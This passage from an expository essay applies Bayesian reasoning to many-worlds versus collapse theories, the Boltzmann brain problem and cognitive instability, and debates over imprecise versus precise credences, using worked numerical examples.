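Neither argument relies on a new measurement, but either could change a reasonable person's credence. Suppose Alice gives a credence of 1/2 to many-worlds and 1/2 to the hypothesis that some one-world theory is true, whether or not anyone has found it. She then accepts Wallace's claim that nobody has found an adequate one-world theory. How much her credence should change depends on how likely it is that nobody would have found one by now if a one-world theory were true. If she thinks that probability is 1/2, the failure favors many-worlds by a factor of at most 2, and her credence in many-worlds rises to at most 2/3. To reach 0.9, she would have to think the probability is at most 1/9.

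If Alice completely accepts the argument against the Born rule, many-worlds doesn't assign any probability to her data, so she has no likelihood to use in Bayes' rule. Adlam and Barandes conclude that we can't accept many-worlds as a result of scientific inquiry, and Alice might reasonably set her credence in it close to zero. The argument doesn't prove that the world has no branches, since a world could branch even if nobody in it could have evidence that it did.

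She is more likely to be unsure. Suppose she is 80 percent confident in their argument and would give many-worlds a credence of 2/3 if it failed. Her overall credence in many-worlds is then 0.2 × 2/3, or about 0.13. If she is only 20 percent confident in the argument, her credence is 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53. With these numbers, her opinion of the Born rule dispute matters more than her opinion of Wallace's argument, which moved her from 1/2 to at most 2/3.

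Someone could also accept both arguments, and conclude that many-worlds fails to account for its evidence and that every known rival fails to cover the full range of physics. It would then be sensible to give most of one's credence to a theory that nobody has thought of yet. Adlam and Barandes similarly recommend that physicists look for another explanation if the best available one isn't good enough.

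### Experiments that could change the odds

Physicists can test collapse theories by looking for interference in larger and larger objects, since a collapse would destroy the interference. In 2025, Sebastian Pedalino and colleagues in Vienna reported interference in clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms. This result barely tests Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber's original theory, because at their suggested rate such a cluster would collapse only about once in 2,000 years. It does limit theories in which collapses are much more frequent.

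Physicists can also look for side effects of collapse, such as the faint radiation that charged particles should give off when collapses jostle them. In 2020, Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search for this radiation with a germanium detector under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain. They found too little for the simplest version of Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose's theory that gravity causes collapse, but did not rule out versions that produce less radiation. Wallace says that experiments have already excluded many collapse theories and may refute or vindicate the whole class in the next few decades.

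Suppose Alice has credences of 0.4 in many-worlds, 0.3 in Bohmian mechanics and 0.3 in collapse theories. If experiments exclude versions that make up half of her credence in collapse, her credence in many-worlds rises to 0.4/0.85, or 0.47. If they exclude every version, it rises to 0.57, which is as high as these experiments can take it, because Bohmian mechanics gains in the same proportion and the odds between the two stay at 4 to 3. A confirmed collapse would reduce her credence in both to almost nothing.

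Deutsch proposed a more direct test in 1985, in which the observer would be a conscious program running on a quantum computer. An experimenter prepares an electron with its spin pointing right, which is an equal superposition of up and down. The program measures whether the spin is up or down, then sends a message that it has seen one definite result, without revealing which. The experimenter then reverses the whole measurement, including the program's memory of the result, and checks whether the electron's spin still points right.

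The spin will point right every time if the observation caused no collapse, but only half the time if it caused a collapse to up or down. Ten successful runs in a row would favor theories without such a collapse by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Alice got the same number from careless updating, but here a single failure in a perfect experiment would be decisive evidence against those theories.

The test is difficult because the message must be the only trace of the measurement that escapes. If even one stray particle carried away information about the result, the interference would disappear whether or not a collapse had occurred. Bohmian mechanics, like many-worlds, predicts that the spin will point right every time, so observing this would not change the odds between them.

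## Boltzmann brains and theories that undermine their own evidence

Deutsch's experiment would be informative because the people who ran it could trust their memory of the result. In a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains, almost nobody could trust their memories, yet the case for such a universe starts from ordinary measurements of how space expands.

### How empty space could produce a brain

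In the nineteenth century Ludwig Boltzmann and others showed that gases become more disordered over time simply because disordered arrangements of molecules vastly outnumber orderly ones. Physicists measure this disorder as *entropy*. A gas can also become more orderly by chance, with a probability proportional to

e^(−drop in entropy)

so large drops are far rarer than small ones. In 1896 Boltzmann suggested that the part of the universe we see might be a huge fluctuation of this kind. As Carroll recounts, Arthur Eddington pointed out the flaw in 1931. If observers came from fluctuations, nearly all of them would come from the smallest fluctuations that could produce an observer, and a single brain requires much less order than a galaxy.

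For most of the twentieth century this problem seemed irrelevant, because an expanding universe thins out until no matter remains to fluctuate. That changed after 1998, when astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is dark energy with a constant density (the cosmological constant). If the acceleration never stops, every observer has a horizon roughly ten billion light-years away, and light from beyond it never reaches them. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that such a horizon gives off faint radiation, as a black hole does. At the measured density of dark energy, the radiation has a temperature of about 10⁻²⁹ degrees above absolute zero and never cools further.

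Carroll uses this temperature to estimate how often a brain would form. He assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, or about a gram of matter. Dividing the energy contained in that matter by the temperature gives the drop in entropy:

drop in entropy ≈ 10⁶⁶

rate of formation ≈ e^(−10⁶⁶)

The expected wait is a number with roughly 10⁶⁶ digits, whether in years or seconds, because changing the unit adds or removes only seven or eight digits. The present age of the universe in seconds has 18 digits.

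A universe that ended today would therefore contain practically no Boltzmann brains. Carroll compares it with one that lasts long enough to return close to its starting state, which takes around e^(10¹²²) seconds. That universe would produce about e^(10¹²²) Boltzmann brains and, on a very generous estimate, at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers. Because the numbers are so far apart, the share of observers who are Boltzmann brains is almost always very close to 0 or 1, and we can usually tell which without defining a conscious brain precisely.

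### Whether the brains would really form

Carroll is not convinced that constant dark energy leads to Boltzmann brains. He, Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack argued that empty space may settle into a quantum state that never changes. A particle detector there would register the radiation, but without a detector nothing would happen, so no particles would move around and occasionally collide to build a brain. The argument assumes many-worlds, although Carroll says a similar one works for Bohmian mechanics. A person's credence in Boltzmann brains can therefore depend partly on how they interpret quantum mechanics.

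Whether Boltzmann brains appear also depends on what counts as an event. Carroll attributes to Seth Lloyd a more permissive standard, under which events of every kind happen even in an unchanging quantum state. Boltzmann brains would then appear in almost any cosmology, including one with no dark energy and a temperature of zero.

Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind raised a different problem in 2002. The region inside a horizon may have only a finite number of independent quantum states. If so, it would never settle down completely but would eventually return close to its earlier states, and fluctuations would produce brains along the way. Nobody can determine whether the number is finite without a quantum theory of gravity. If that theory also allows a form of empty space with no dark energy, the number of states is infinite and Carroll's argument may still work.

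Empty space might also be unstable. A tiny region could change into a form with lower energy and spread outward at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. To prevent Boltzmann brains, about one such bubble would have to start in each horizon-sized region every ten billion years, because at lower rates the space between bubbles grows too fast for them to fill. Measurements of the Higgs boson make such a rate conceivable. At that rate, the chance that a bubble would reach Earth during a hundred-year life is only about one in 100 million.

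Astronomers have also begun to doubt that dark energy is constant. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team reported results from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. When they combined these with the cosmic microwave background and catalogs of supernovae, dark energy that changes over time, and has recently been weakening, fit the data better than constant dark energy. The preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova catalog. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a preference that strong between about once in 200 times and once in 40,000. Physicists usually wait for five standard deviations before announcing a discovery.

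Weakening dark energy would not necessarily prevent Boltzmann brains. DESI measures dark energy's past behavior, and the density could level off at a lower value in the future. In Carroll's formulas, the temperature of empty space is proportional to the square root of the density, while the maximum entropy inside the horizon is inversely proportional to the density. If the density leveled off at a hundredth of its present value, the exponent in the wait for a brain would rise from 10⁶⁶ to 10⁶⁷. But the exponent in the time the universe takes to repeat itself would rise from 10¹²² to 10¹²⁴, so brains would still have more than enough time to form. In this picture, the problem disappears only if dark energy eventually falls to zero or below, or if something else ends the present form of space before brains form.

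### Cognitive instability

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, set out the skeptical argument in two steps:

1. Scientific evidence supports a universe in which nearly all the brains that ever have your exact experience are Boltzmann brains.
2. You can't tell which of these brains you are, so by indifference you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

Carroll thinks that having arms and legs and sitting in a room doesn't show that you aren't a random fluctuation, because a universe that lasts long enough also produces bodies, rooms and telescopes by chance. Richard Feynman observed that someone inside a fluctuation should expect disorder wherever they look next. Finding more order therefore seems to count against being in one, although the memory of having looked could also be a fluctuation.

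Carroll objects that such a theory is *cognitively unstable*, meaning that it can't be both true and justifiably believed. If you accept the theory and conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain, you must also conclude that your memories formed at random, including those of the telescope data that led you to the theory. You then no longer have any reason to accept it. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, compares continuing to accept the theory to staying confident that it is 8:17 when your only evidence is a clock that you have learned shows random times.

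The belief that you are an ordinary observer seems unstable too. If it is true, you can trust the telescope data, which support a universe full of Boltzmann brains. Indifference then implies that you are probably one of them.

Carroll gives cosmologies dominated by Boltzmann brains a prior of zero, or very close to it. He lowers the credence in the whole cosmology rather than assuming that we are among its few ordinary observers, because we can't check that assumption. He accepts that a theory of this kind could be true, and defends the low prior partly on pragmatic grounds. The low prior is also useful to cosmologists because it implies that they should modify any model that leads to Boltzmann brains or look for a better one. But with a prior of exactly zero, no future measurement could raise the credence in such a model, however well it fitted the data.

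### The Labelscramble case

Elga argues that the instability is an illusion, using a simpler case. You swallow a pill from a bottle that you are fairly sure contains aspirin. Then you read the label, which says the drug is Labelscramble and makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you trust the label, you should think you have taken a drug that makes labels untrustworthy, which is a reason to distrust this one. But if you then conclude that you haven't taken the drug, you no longer have that reason. Elga describes three versions of the case, and Bayes' rule gives a definite answer in each.

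In the first version, you were certain beforehand that the bottle had an accurate label and that only Labelscramble could make you misread it. You could therefore have seen these words only if you had taken the drug. Even if the drug had just a one-in-a-million chance of producing them, you should be certain that you took it, because the chance without the drug was zero. You are hallucinating a label that happens to be correct. Your reason for believing this is that the experience was more probable if you took the drug, which doesn't require you to trust your eyes.

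In the second version, you begin with a small credence in each of many possible problems, such as a different hallucinogen, a printing error or failing eyesight. Suppose there are 50 such problems, including Labelscramble, all equally probable at the start and equally likely to make you see this label. You should now be almost sure that something is wrong, but your credence in each one should be only about 2 percent.

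The third version specifies what you would see under each problem. If someone labeled the bottle at random, they used the name of a real drug. If you took Labelscramble, you would see 100 random characters, nearly always gibberish. With 20,000 real drugs and an alphabet of 27 characters, the probability of seeing this label is 1 in 20,000 if the bottle was labeled at random and about 1 in 10¹⁴³ if you took Labelscramble. Reading "Labelscramble" is then overwhelming evidence that you did *not* take Labelscramble, although it is still strong evidence that something is wrong.

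### Coherent experience as evidence

A similar comparison applies to Boltzmann brains, which form at random and so can have any experience, including complete chaos. Ordinary observers mostly have orderly experiences because they perceive an orderly world. In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page uses this difference to compare cosmological theories.

Here is a version of Page's calculation with small, invented numbers. In a small universe, 1,000 orderly experiences are possible, and one ordinary observer has each. A large universe contains the same ordinary observers and also a billion Boltzmann brains. The brains are spread evenly over a million possible experiences, of which only 1,000 are orderly, so 1,000 brains have each experience. If you are equally likely to be any observer in your universe, then:

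P(your experience | small universe) = 1/1,000

P(your experience | large universe) = 1,001/1,000,001,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000

Your orderly experience therefore favors the small universe by a factor of about 1,000. Page notes that theories with Boltzmann brains are often simpler and may deserve a higher prior. But even if you started at 100 to 1 in favor of the large universe, you would end at about 10 to 1 against it. The real ratio of disorderly to orderly experiences is presumably much greater than in this example, which would strengthen the evidence against the large universe.

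Page's argument lowers your credence in the cosmology. But if you still believe in the large universe, you still have reason to think you are a Boltzmann brain, because 1,000 of the 1,001 observers there who have your experience are Boltzmann brains.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield instead calculate the credence that you are a Boltzmann brain. They use illustrative prior odds of 1 to 100, although they consider the real prior far lower. With the same numbers of possible experiences as before, your experience has a probability of 1/1,000,000 if you are a Boltzmann brain and 1/1,000 if you are an ordinary observer:

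posterior odds = 1/100 × (1/1,000,000)/(1/1,000) = 1/100,000

The evidence would have to favor the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain by a factor of more than 100 to make it more likely than not. Dogramaci and Schoenfield see no reason to think the evidence favors it at all. They reach the same conclusion on another view of evidence, which holds that when you see an apple, you learn that there is an apple in front of you. Almost all Boltzmann brains are surrounded by empty space, so this evidence is also less probable for a Boltzmann brain than for an ordinary observer.

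### Brains with exactly your evidence

In a large enough universe, Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers even if this calculation counts only the brains and observers with exactly *your* experience. One might otherwise object that it counts the wrong brains, since most Boltzmann brains have chaotic experiences.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield reply that your experience can support a specific hypothesis without supporting the general one. Before your experience, the probability that you were a Boltzmann brain who would have exactly this experience was about 1/100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 100 million. Afterwards it is about one in 100,000, a thousandfold increase. But the probability that you are a Boltzmann brain of any kind has fallen from about 1/100 to the same one in 100,000, because your experience rules out that you are a Boltzmann brain with a different experience.

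This arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the prior odds. For a universe with a billion Boltzmann brains and 1,000 ordinary observers, someone who accepts indifference would reject odds of 1 to 100 and start with odds of a million to one in favor of being a Boltzmann brain. Orderly experience would reduce these odds by a factor of 1,000, which still leaves 1,000 to 1. Dogramaci and Schoenfield therefore have to reject indifference as well as appeal to the coherence of our experience.

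The table below gives the results for the same two universes with equal priors. In the last row, the overall prior odds of being a Boltzmann brain are 1 to 100.

| Assumption | Credence in the large universe | Credence in being a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| You are a random member of all observers in your universe (Page) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| You are a random member of those with exactly your experience | 0.5 | 0.5 |
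| Universes with more observers like you get extra credence (self-indication) | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| You started out confident of being an ordinary observer, whatever the universe (Dogramaci and Schoenfield) | 0.5 | 0.00001 |

Carroll prefers to reason as if he were chosen at random from the observers who have exactly his data, because he considers broader classes presumptuous. Orderly experience then doesn't count against the large universe, so he has to reject that universe by giving it a lower prior. Self-indication reverses Page's result, which is a serious problem for anyone who adopted it to solve other puzzles about observers.

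### The dispute over indifference

Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue that indifference has an absurd consequence. Let H be the hypothesis that nearly all brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. According to indifference, you are more likely to be a Boltzmann brain if H is true than if it is false.
2. By Bayes' rule, H must then be more probable if you are a Boltzmann brain than if you are an ordinary observer.
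3. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your evidence is random, so it can't make H probable.
4. Your evidence therefore can't make H probable even if we suppose that you are an ordinary observer.

This does seem absurd. An ordinary observer with reliable instruments could in principle survey many brains and find that nearly all of them were Boltzmann brains.

In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard defends indifference by arguing that random evidence can make H probable. H concerns only the brains that have your particular evidence, and ordinary observers may almost never get that evidence. Suppose you remember tossing 100 fair coins and getting 100 tails. An ordinary observer who tosses 100 coins has about one chance in 10³⁰ of getting all tails. A Boltzmann brain with a random memory of 100 tosses might remember any number of tails from 0 to 100, so it has about one chance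 in 101 of remembering 100. Even if only a tenth of the brains that remember 100 tosses are Boltzmann brains, we should expect Boltzmann brains that remember 100 tails to outnumber ordinary observers who do by about 10²⁷ to 1.

H can therefore be probable even where Boltzmann brains are rare. The same reasoning applies to a survey that finds only Boltzmann brains, since few ordinary observers would get that result unless Boltzmann brains were common. Pittard seems to have answered the charge of absurdity. He argues for indifference on the grounds that "I am this observer" and "I am that one" describe exactly the same world, so considerations such as simplicity give no reason to prefer either. This is plausible, but some approaches to induction treat the two differently.

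According to Elga, if we reject indifference, we can follow the telescope data and stably believe that we are ordinary humans in a large universe. If we accept it, the main competing hypotheses are that we are ordinary humans in a small universe and that we are Boltzmann brains in a large one.

The numbers in the table leave out the telescope data, which would be surprising in a small universe. Suppose these data make our experience 100 times less probable in a small universe. Orderly experience favored the small universe by a factor of 1,000, so the total evidence still favors it by a factor of 10. We should then conclude that the universe is small and that the telescope data are misleading. As in the third version of the pill case, evidence that seems to point to a hypothesis can count against it.

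If the data instead made our experience a million times less probable in a small universe, they would favor being a Boltzmann brain over being an ordinary human there by a factor of 1,000. But other explanations, such as an elaborate hoax or a mental breakdown, might then do better than either. As in the second pill case, we would be sure that something was wrong but not know what. Elga thinks we should become confident of being Boltzmann brains only if our evidence were vastly more probable on that hypothesis than on any competing one, which he considers implausible. If it were, the belief would be stable, as in the first pill case, because the likelihoods would support it without our having to trust our memories.

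### Evidence about the evidence

*A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics* (Wallace, 2022) distinguishes *primary evidence*, which directly supports a theory, from *proximal evidence*, which is our evidence for the primary evidence and consists largely of records and testimony. For dark energy, the primary evidence is telescope data. Few people have analyzed that data themselves, so for most of us the proximal evidence is articles about it and our memories of reading them.

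As Dogramaci and Schoenfield explain the argument, Wallace makes two assumptions. Given our proximal evidence, it is very probably a reliable guide to the primary evidence. But if the theory is also true, it is very probably unreliable, because we are probably Boltzmann brains. The laws of probability then limit the credence we can have in the theory:

P(theory | records) ≤ P(unreliable | records) / P(unreliable | records and theory)

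The limit holds because the probability that the theory is true and the records are unreliable can't exceed the probability that the records are unreliable. If we are 99 percent confident in our records, but would be 99 percent confident that they were unreliable if the theory were true, our credence in the theory can be at most 0.01/0.99, or about 1 percent. Wallace's argument therefore lowers the credence in the cosmology, as Carroll's does, but it derives the low value from probabilities we might already accept.

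Both assumptions are open to question. Someone who rejects indifference can believe in a universe full of Boltzmann brains and still trust their records. A skeptic will deny that we should remain confident in our records after reading what they contain. Pittard makes this second objection more precise by pointing out that a low prior for being deceived doesn't guarantee a low posterior. Suppose you collect 100 coins from different places, toss them all in the woods, and see 100 tails. Even if you began almost certain that you weren't dreaming, you should now take that possibility seriously, because a dream about tossing coins could easily include this result, while chance would produce it only about once in 10³⁰ times.

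Pittard uses this point to build a new skeptical argument that doesn't require anyone to believe that they are a Boltzmann brain. Suppose you seem to have learned that cosmologists agree that well-supported models predict a vast majority of Boltzmann brains among those with your experience. There are three possibilities:

- The prediction is true. By indifference, you are then probably a Boltzmann brain.
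- The cosmologists do agree, but the prediction is false.
- The prediction is false and the cosmologists don't agree. You have somehow been misled about them, perhaps by a dream, a hoax or a simulation.

Pittard argues that you can keep your ordinary confidence in your view of the world only if you believe the cosmologists are wrong. As the evidence for the prediction appears to grow stronger, this becomes harder to believe. At some point it might be more reasonable to conclude that you have been misled about what cosmologists think. Dogramaci and Schoenfield set aside other skeptical hypotheses at the start, so their likelihoods don't prevent this.

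We are far from that point, and Pittard concedes that the present evidence is too weak to create much pressure. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the leading cosmological models are wrong about the distant future, and a one-in-a-billion chance that you are dreaming or the victim of a hoax that would produce the same articles. The first is then 100 million times more probable. DESI's results make an error in the models more plausible, since they suggest that the models may be wrong to treat dark energy as constant. Nonscientific assumptions could also be wrong, such as the assumption that a randomly formed copy of your brain would have your experiences. Pittard's argument becomes a practical worry only if such errors seem less likely than radical deception.

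### What we take as given

The conclusion also depends on which facts we start from. In *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) consider a version of the problem closer to Boltzmann's own, in which the question is whether our present surroundings are a fluctuation. They model the universe's entropy as changing at random, under rules that are the same forward and backward in time. These rules imply nothing specific about our past until we add the entropy's value at one or more times.

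For example, a sealed jar might have most of its gas molecules in the left half. If all you know besides this is that nobody has touched the jar for a long time, you are probably seeing a fluctuation at its peak, so the molecules were probably more evenly spread a moment ago and will be again a moment from now. If you know instead that someone released all the gas at the left end a second ago, you can conclude that it has been spreading out since then.

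| Entropy we take as given | What follows |
|---|---|
| The present value | Entropy was higher in the past, so our records are products of chance |
| The value at the Big Bang | Entropy has risen ever since, as the second law of thermodynamics says |
| Both values | Entropy has risen overall, but may have fallen slightly just before the present |
| The value in the year 1000 | Entropy has risen since 1000, but records of anything earlier are false |

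Wolpert and colleagues argue that Bayesians should condition on every entropy value they have strong reason to believe. We have good evidence about both the present and the Big Bang, and using both rules out the standard Boltzmann brain hypothesis. However, our evidence about the Big Bang consists of records, and we use the second law to justify trusting them. The second law seems to depend on low entropy at the Big Bang, so the reasoning is circular unless we assume from the start that some records are reliable.

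The year 1000 example also shows a limit of the cognitive instability argument. In that universe, the records of modern physics experiments would be accurate, so physicists could use them to discover the laws that make such fluctuations possible. Their reasoning would not undermine itself, yet everything they believed about ancient Rome would be false. More generally, we should reject an argument that contradicts itself, but its conclusion could still be true. Wolpert and colleagues take no position on whether we are fluctuations. Their analysis concerns our credence about our past and doesn't favor one cosmology over another.

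### Boltzmann brains as a problem of induction

Ebtekar and colleagues object to conditioning on the entropy at the Big Bang and today, because we can't observe either directly. In September 2026 they argued that the problem isn't specific to particular cosmologies and would arise even if the universe contained no Boltzmann brains.

If you give equal credence to every possible sequence of observations, you learn nothing from the past, as in the example with 19 inputs. You should then expect any order to disappear immediately, as it would for a Boltzmann brain. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help if you give equal credence to every possible state of the universe, because nearly all of those states are disordered.

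Even a reliable memory barely helps. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine someone who starts with a gigabyte of memory, most of it blank, but gives equal credence to every state of everything else. This person can record some observations, but the entropy they assign to the universe can never fall more than a gigabyte below its maximum. A gigabyte is less than 10⁻¹³ joules per kelvin, far too little for them to infer anything as large and orderly as a planet. We normally infer large amounts of order from small amounts of data, which is impossible with this prior.

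Their solution is the universal prior, which favors hypotheses with shorter programs. They cite work by Hutter and Müller showing that observers with such a prior will regard themselves as ordinary even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. Two explanations of an orderly life illustrate why. A program that simulates physics and picks out an ordinary observer gets much of the order from the laws of physics. A program that picks out a randomly formed brain has to specify the orderly experience piece by piece, because almost all random brains experience something else. If the ordinary explanation is 1,000 bits shorter, the prior favors it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

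This approach rejects indifference. Two observers in the same world can have different weights because one takes more bits to specify, and the existence of many copies of a brain doesn't by itself make you likely to be one of them. Much as in Dogramaci and Schoenfield's approach, your credence in being a Boltzmann brain therefore stays very low, and your credence in the cosmology can be based on the telescope data. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to judge a cosmology by how many Boltzmann brains it contains, which contradicts Carroll.

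A defender of indifference can reply that the length of a program is a strange basis for deciding who you are, since you know nothing that separates you from your copies. The choice of programming language is also somewhat arbitrary, but it matters less here than for many-worlds, where a 20-bit difference between languages could reverse the conclusion. In the example above, a change of language would have to offset a 1,000-bit difference to favor Boltzmann brains, and the difference is probably much larger for an actual lifetime of orderly experience.

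## Whether one number can represent near-ignorance

The principle of indifference and the universal prior both turn near-ignorance into an exact number. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads, and the same credence that a certain star in a distant galaxy has more than four planets, a question you know almost nothing about. You have good evidence that 0.5 is the right credence for the coin, but for the star you just have no evidence for any other number.

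The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is how far it favors one side, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. The two credences reflect the same balance but very different weights. The difference in weight can also affect choices. Suppose you can't decide between winning $100 if the coin lands heads and winning $100 if the star has more than four planets. If you considered the two equally probable, raising the prize for heads to $101 would make you choose heads. If you still can't decide, you didn't consider them equally probable.

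### Neutral evidence and evidence against

Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, argues that no probability can express completely neutral evidence. In one example, he imagines two multiverses in which Planck's constant, h, which sets the scale of quantum effects, differs between universes. In the first, we have no idea what values h takes. In the second, we know that a random process sets h in each new universe and spreads its values widely. We therefore have strong evidence in the second case that h in a given universe lies outside any particular narrow range, while in the first we have no evidence either way. But a Bayesian who spreads credence evenly over the possible values will be nearly certain in both cases that h lies outside the range.

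*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) gives a more familiar example. If 20,000 word counts seem equally plausible for Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, the probability that it has exactly 16,633 words is 1/20,000. We might give a similar probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, but only the screenplay claim would astonish us if it turned out to be true.

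A Bayesian can explain this difference without giving up single numbers. Every exact word count was improbable, but one of them had to be correct, whereas it was very probable that someone else wrote the screenplay. Most people would also bet at long odds against 16,633 words. Norton's argument is more convincing for h, because we don't know how to divide up its possible values.

Van Fraassen's cube factory led many philosophers to distrust the principle of indifference. Norton keeps the principle and gives up the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up. If we know nothing about a quantity h, we should be equally ignorant about whether it lies between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 2, in some chosen unit. The same should hold for its square root, which lies between 1 and 2 when h lies between 1 and 4. So "between 1 and 2" and "between 1 and 4" each have as much support as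 "between 0 and 1", and therefore as much as each other. Norton therefore gives every claim that the evidence leaves completely open the same value, which he calls I.

On this view, joining many neutral possibilities together never produces a well-supported claim, and Norton thinks several famous arguments wrongly assume that it can. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen reasoned that because there is only one way for nothing to exist but infinitely many ways for something to exist, the probability that nothing exists is 0. Norton thinks Bostrom makes the same mistake when he infers from a huge number of simulated people that we are almost certainly among them.

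Norton also shows how an arbitrary prior can come to look like knowledge. Suppose a constant could have any of infinitely many values, and a Bayesian with no relevant evidence gives the 135th value a credence of 0.00095 and the 136th a credence of 0.00005. Evidence then rules out every value except these two. By Bayes' rule, the credences become 0.95 and 0.05, although only the original guess favored one value over the other.

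However, Norton acknowledges that he has no complete logic to replace probability. His value I also seems too coarse for making choices. A prize you win if h lies between 1 and 4 is better than the same prize if you win it only when h lies between 1 and 2, because you win the first in every case where you win the second, and in some others. Norton's rule gives both claims the same support, so it gives no reason to prefer the first.

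### How imprecise credences work

An *imprecise credence* is a set of probabilities. The philosopher James Joyce compares it to a committee whose members each have precise credences but disagree. You believe whatever all the members agree on. When you get new evidence, each member applies Bayes' rule, and the new range runs from the lowest result to the highest.

Suppose the members' credences in a hypothesis run from 0.1 to 0.9, and the evidence favors it by a Bayes factor of 10. The lowest odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a credence of 0.53, and the highest rise from 9:1 to 90:1, a credence of 0.99.

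| Credence before | After a Bayes factor of 10 | After a Bayes factor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.99 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The bottom row illustrates a problem called *inertia*. A credence of exactly 0 or 1 never changes. Removing 0 and 1 from the set doesn't help if it still contains credences arbitrarily close to them, because any finite amount of evidence will barely move some of those credences. As Benétreau-Dupin points out, the full range from 0 to 1 meets all of Norton's conditions for representing ignorance, but someone who starts with it can never learn anything. Statisticians who use imprecise probabilities therefore prefer "near-ignorance", a wide range that stops short of 0 and 1. This solves the problem but requires choosing where the range stops.

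Benétreau-Dupin illustrates near-ignorance with three rival hypotheses and a committee of three. Each member gives a different hypothesis a credence of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, so the credence in each hypothesis ranges from 0.05 to 0.9. Giving each hypothesis a credence of 1/3 would mean considering each one twice as likely to be false as true. The members don't agree on that, but they all consider "the first or the second" more probable than "the first" alone, a comparison that Norton's single value can't express.

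Norton also rejects using a set of probability functions, because it imitates a logic without additive probabilities by combining many additive ones. That description is fair, but the set can at least be updated on evidence in a well-defined way, which Norton's logic allows only in special cases.

### Dilation

Learning something can also make an imprecise credence wider, which philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose your credence that the star has more than four planets runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and a friend knows whether it does. Your friend tosses a fair coin where you can't see it and promises to tell you whether the coin and the star "match". They match if the coin lands heads and the star has more than four planets, or if it lands tails and the star has four or fewer.

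Your friend says they match. The coin must then have landed heads if the star has more than four planets and tails otherwise, so your credence in heads now also runs from 0.1 to 0.9. It would have widened to the same range if your friend had said they didn't match. So you know before asking that either answer will replace your precise credence of 0.5 with near-ignorance, and you might reasonably prefer not to ask.

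With a precise credence of 0.5 about the star, your credence in heads would have stayed at 0.5. Defenders of imprecise credences can answer that you have learned that heads and the number of planets are linked, and that every probability function in your set reflects this. According to the encyclopedia, a range only summarizes the full set of probabilities and leaves out connections like this one. That explains why dilation happens, but it is still strange that a true and relevant answer should leave you with no definite credence about a fair coin.

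### Joyce's defense of imprecision

Joyce argues that vague evidence cannot support a precise credence. In his view, imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", not a way of coping with limited brainpower. A much more intelligent person who knew as little as you do about the star would have no better reason to choose 0.5 over 0.6. If they chose 0.5 anyway, they would have to act as though it were better supported.

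One objection to using a range is that it replaces one arbitrary number with two. If the evidence doesn't justify 0.5 over 0.51, it presumably doesn't justify a lower limit of 0.1 over 0.11 either. Some defenders of ranges answer that the limits should be vague too. Vague limits describe a person's opinion more faithfully but are harder to calculate with.

Experiments give some evidence that people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No precise credences can explain both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. Imprecise credences can explain both if the credence in blue is the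 whole range from 0 to 2/3 and the person judges each bet by its worst case.

The encyclopedia reports other explanations, including suspicion that the person offering the bet has rigged it. Some experiments have also found the pattern less often than expected. Whatever the explanation, these choices are evidence only of how people decide, so they don't establish Joyce's claim about how people should decide.

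Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, find a conflict between Joyce's two positions. Accuracy arguments usually measure error so that anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to be more accurate than any others. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues to argue that no measure of this kind works for imprecise credences. Joyce's accuracy argument therefore can't simply be extended to ranges, although his argument from unspecific evidence doesn't depend on it.

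### Elga's argument for precise credences

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences. He begins with a case that seems to favor Joyce. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, and the question is how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. A range, such as 0.1 to 0.8, seems a natural answer.

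Elga then offers you two bets on this claim, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if the claim is true and lose $10 if it is false.

If you take both bets, you are certain to gain $5. You know in advance that both will be offered and that you will learn nothing about the claim in between. Elga's main premise is that a rational person who cares only about money would not reject both.

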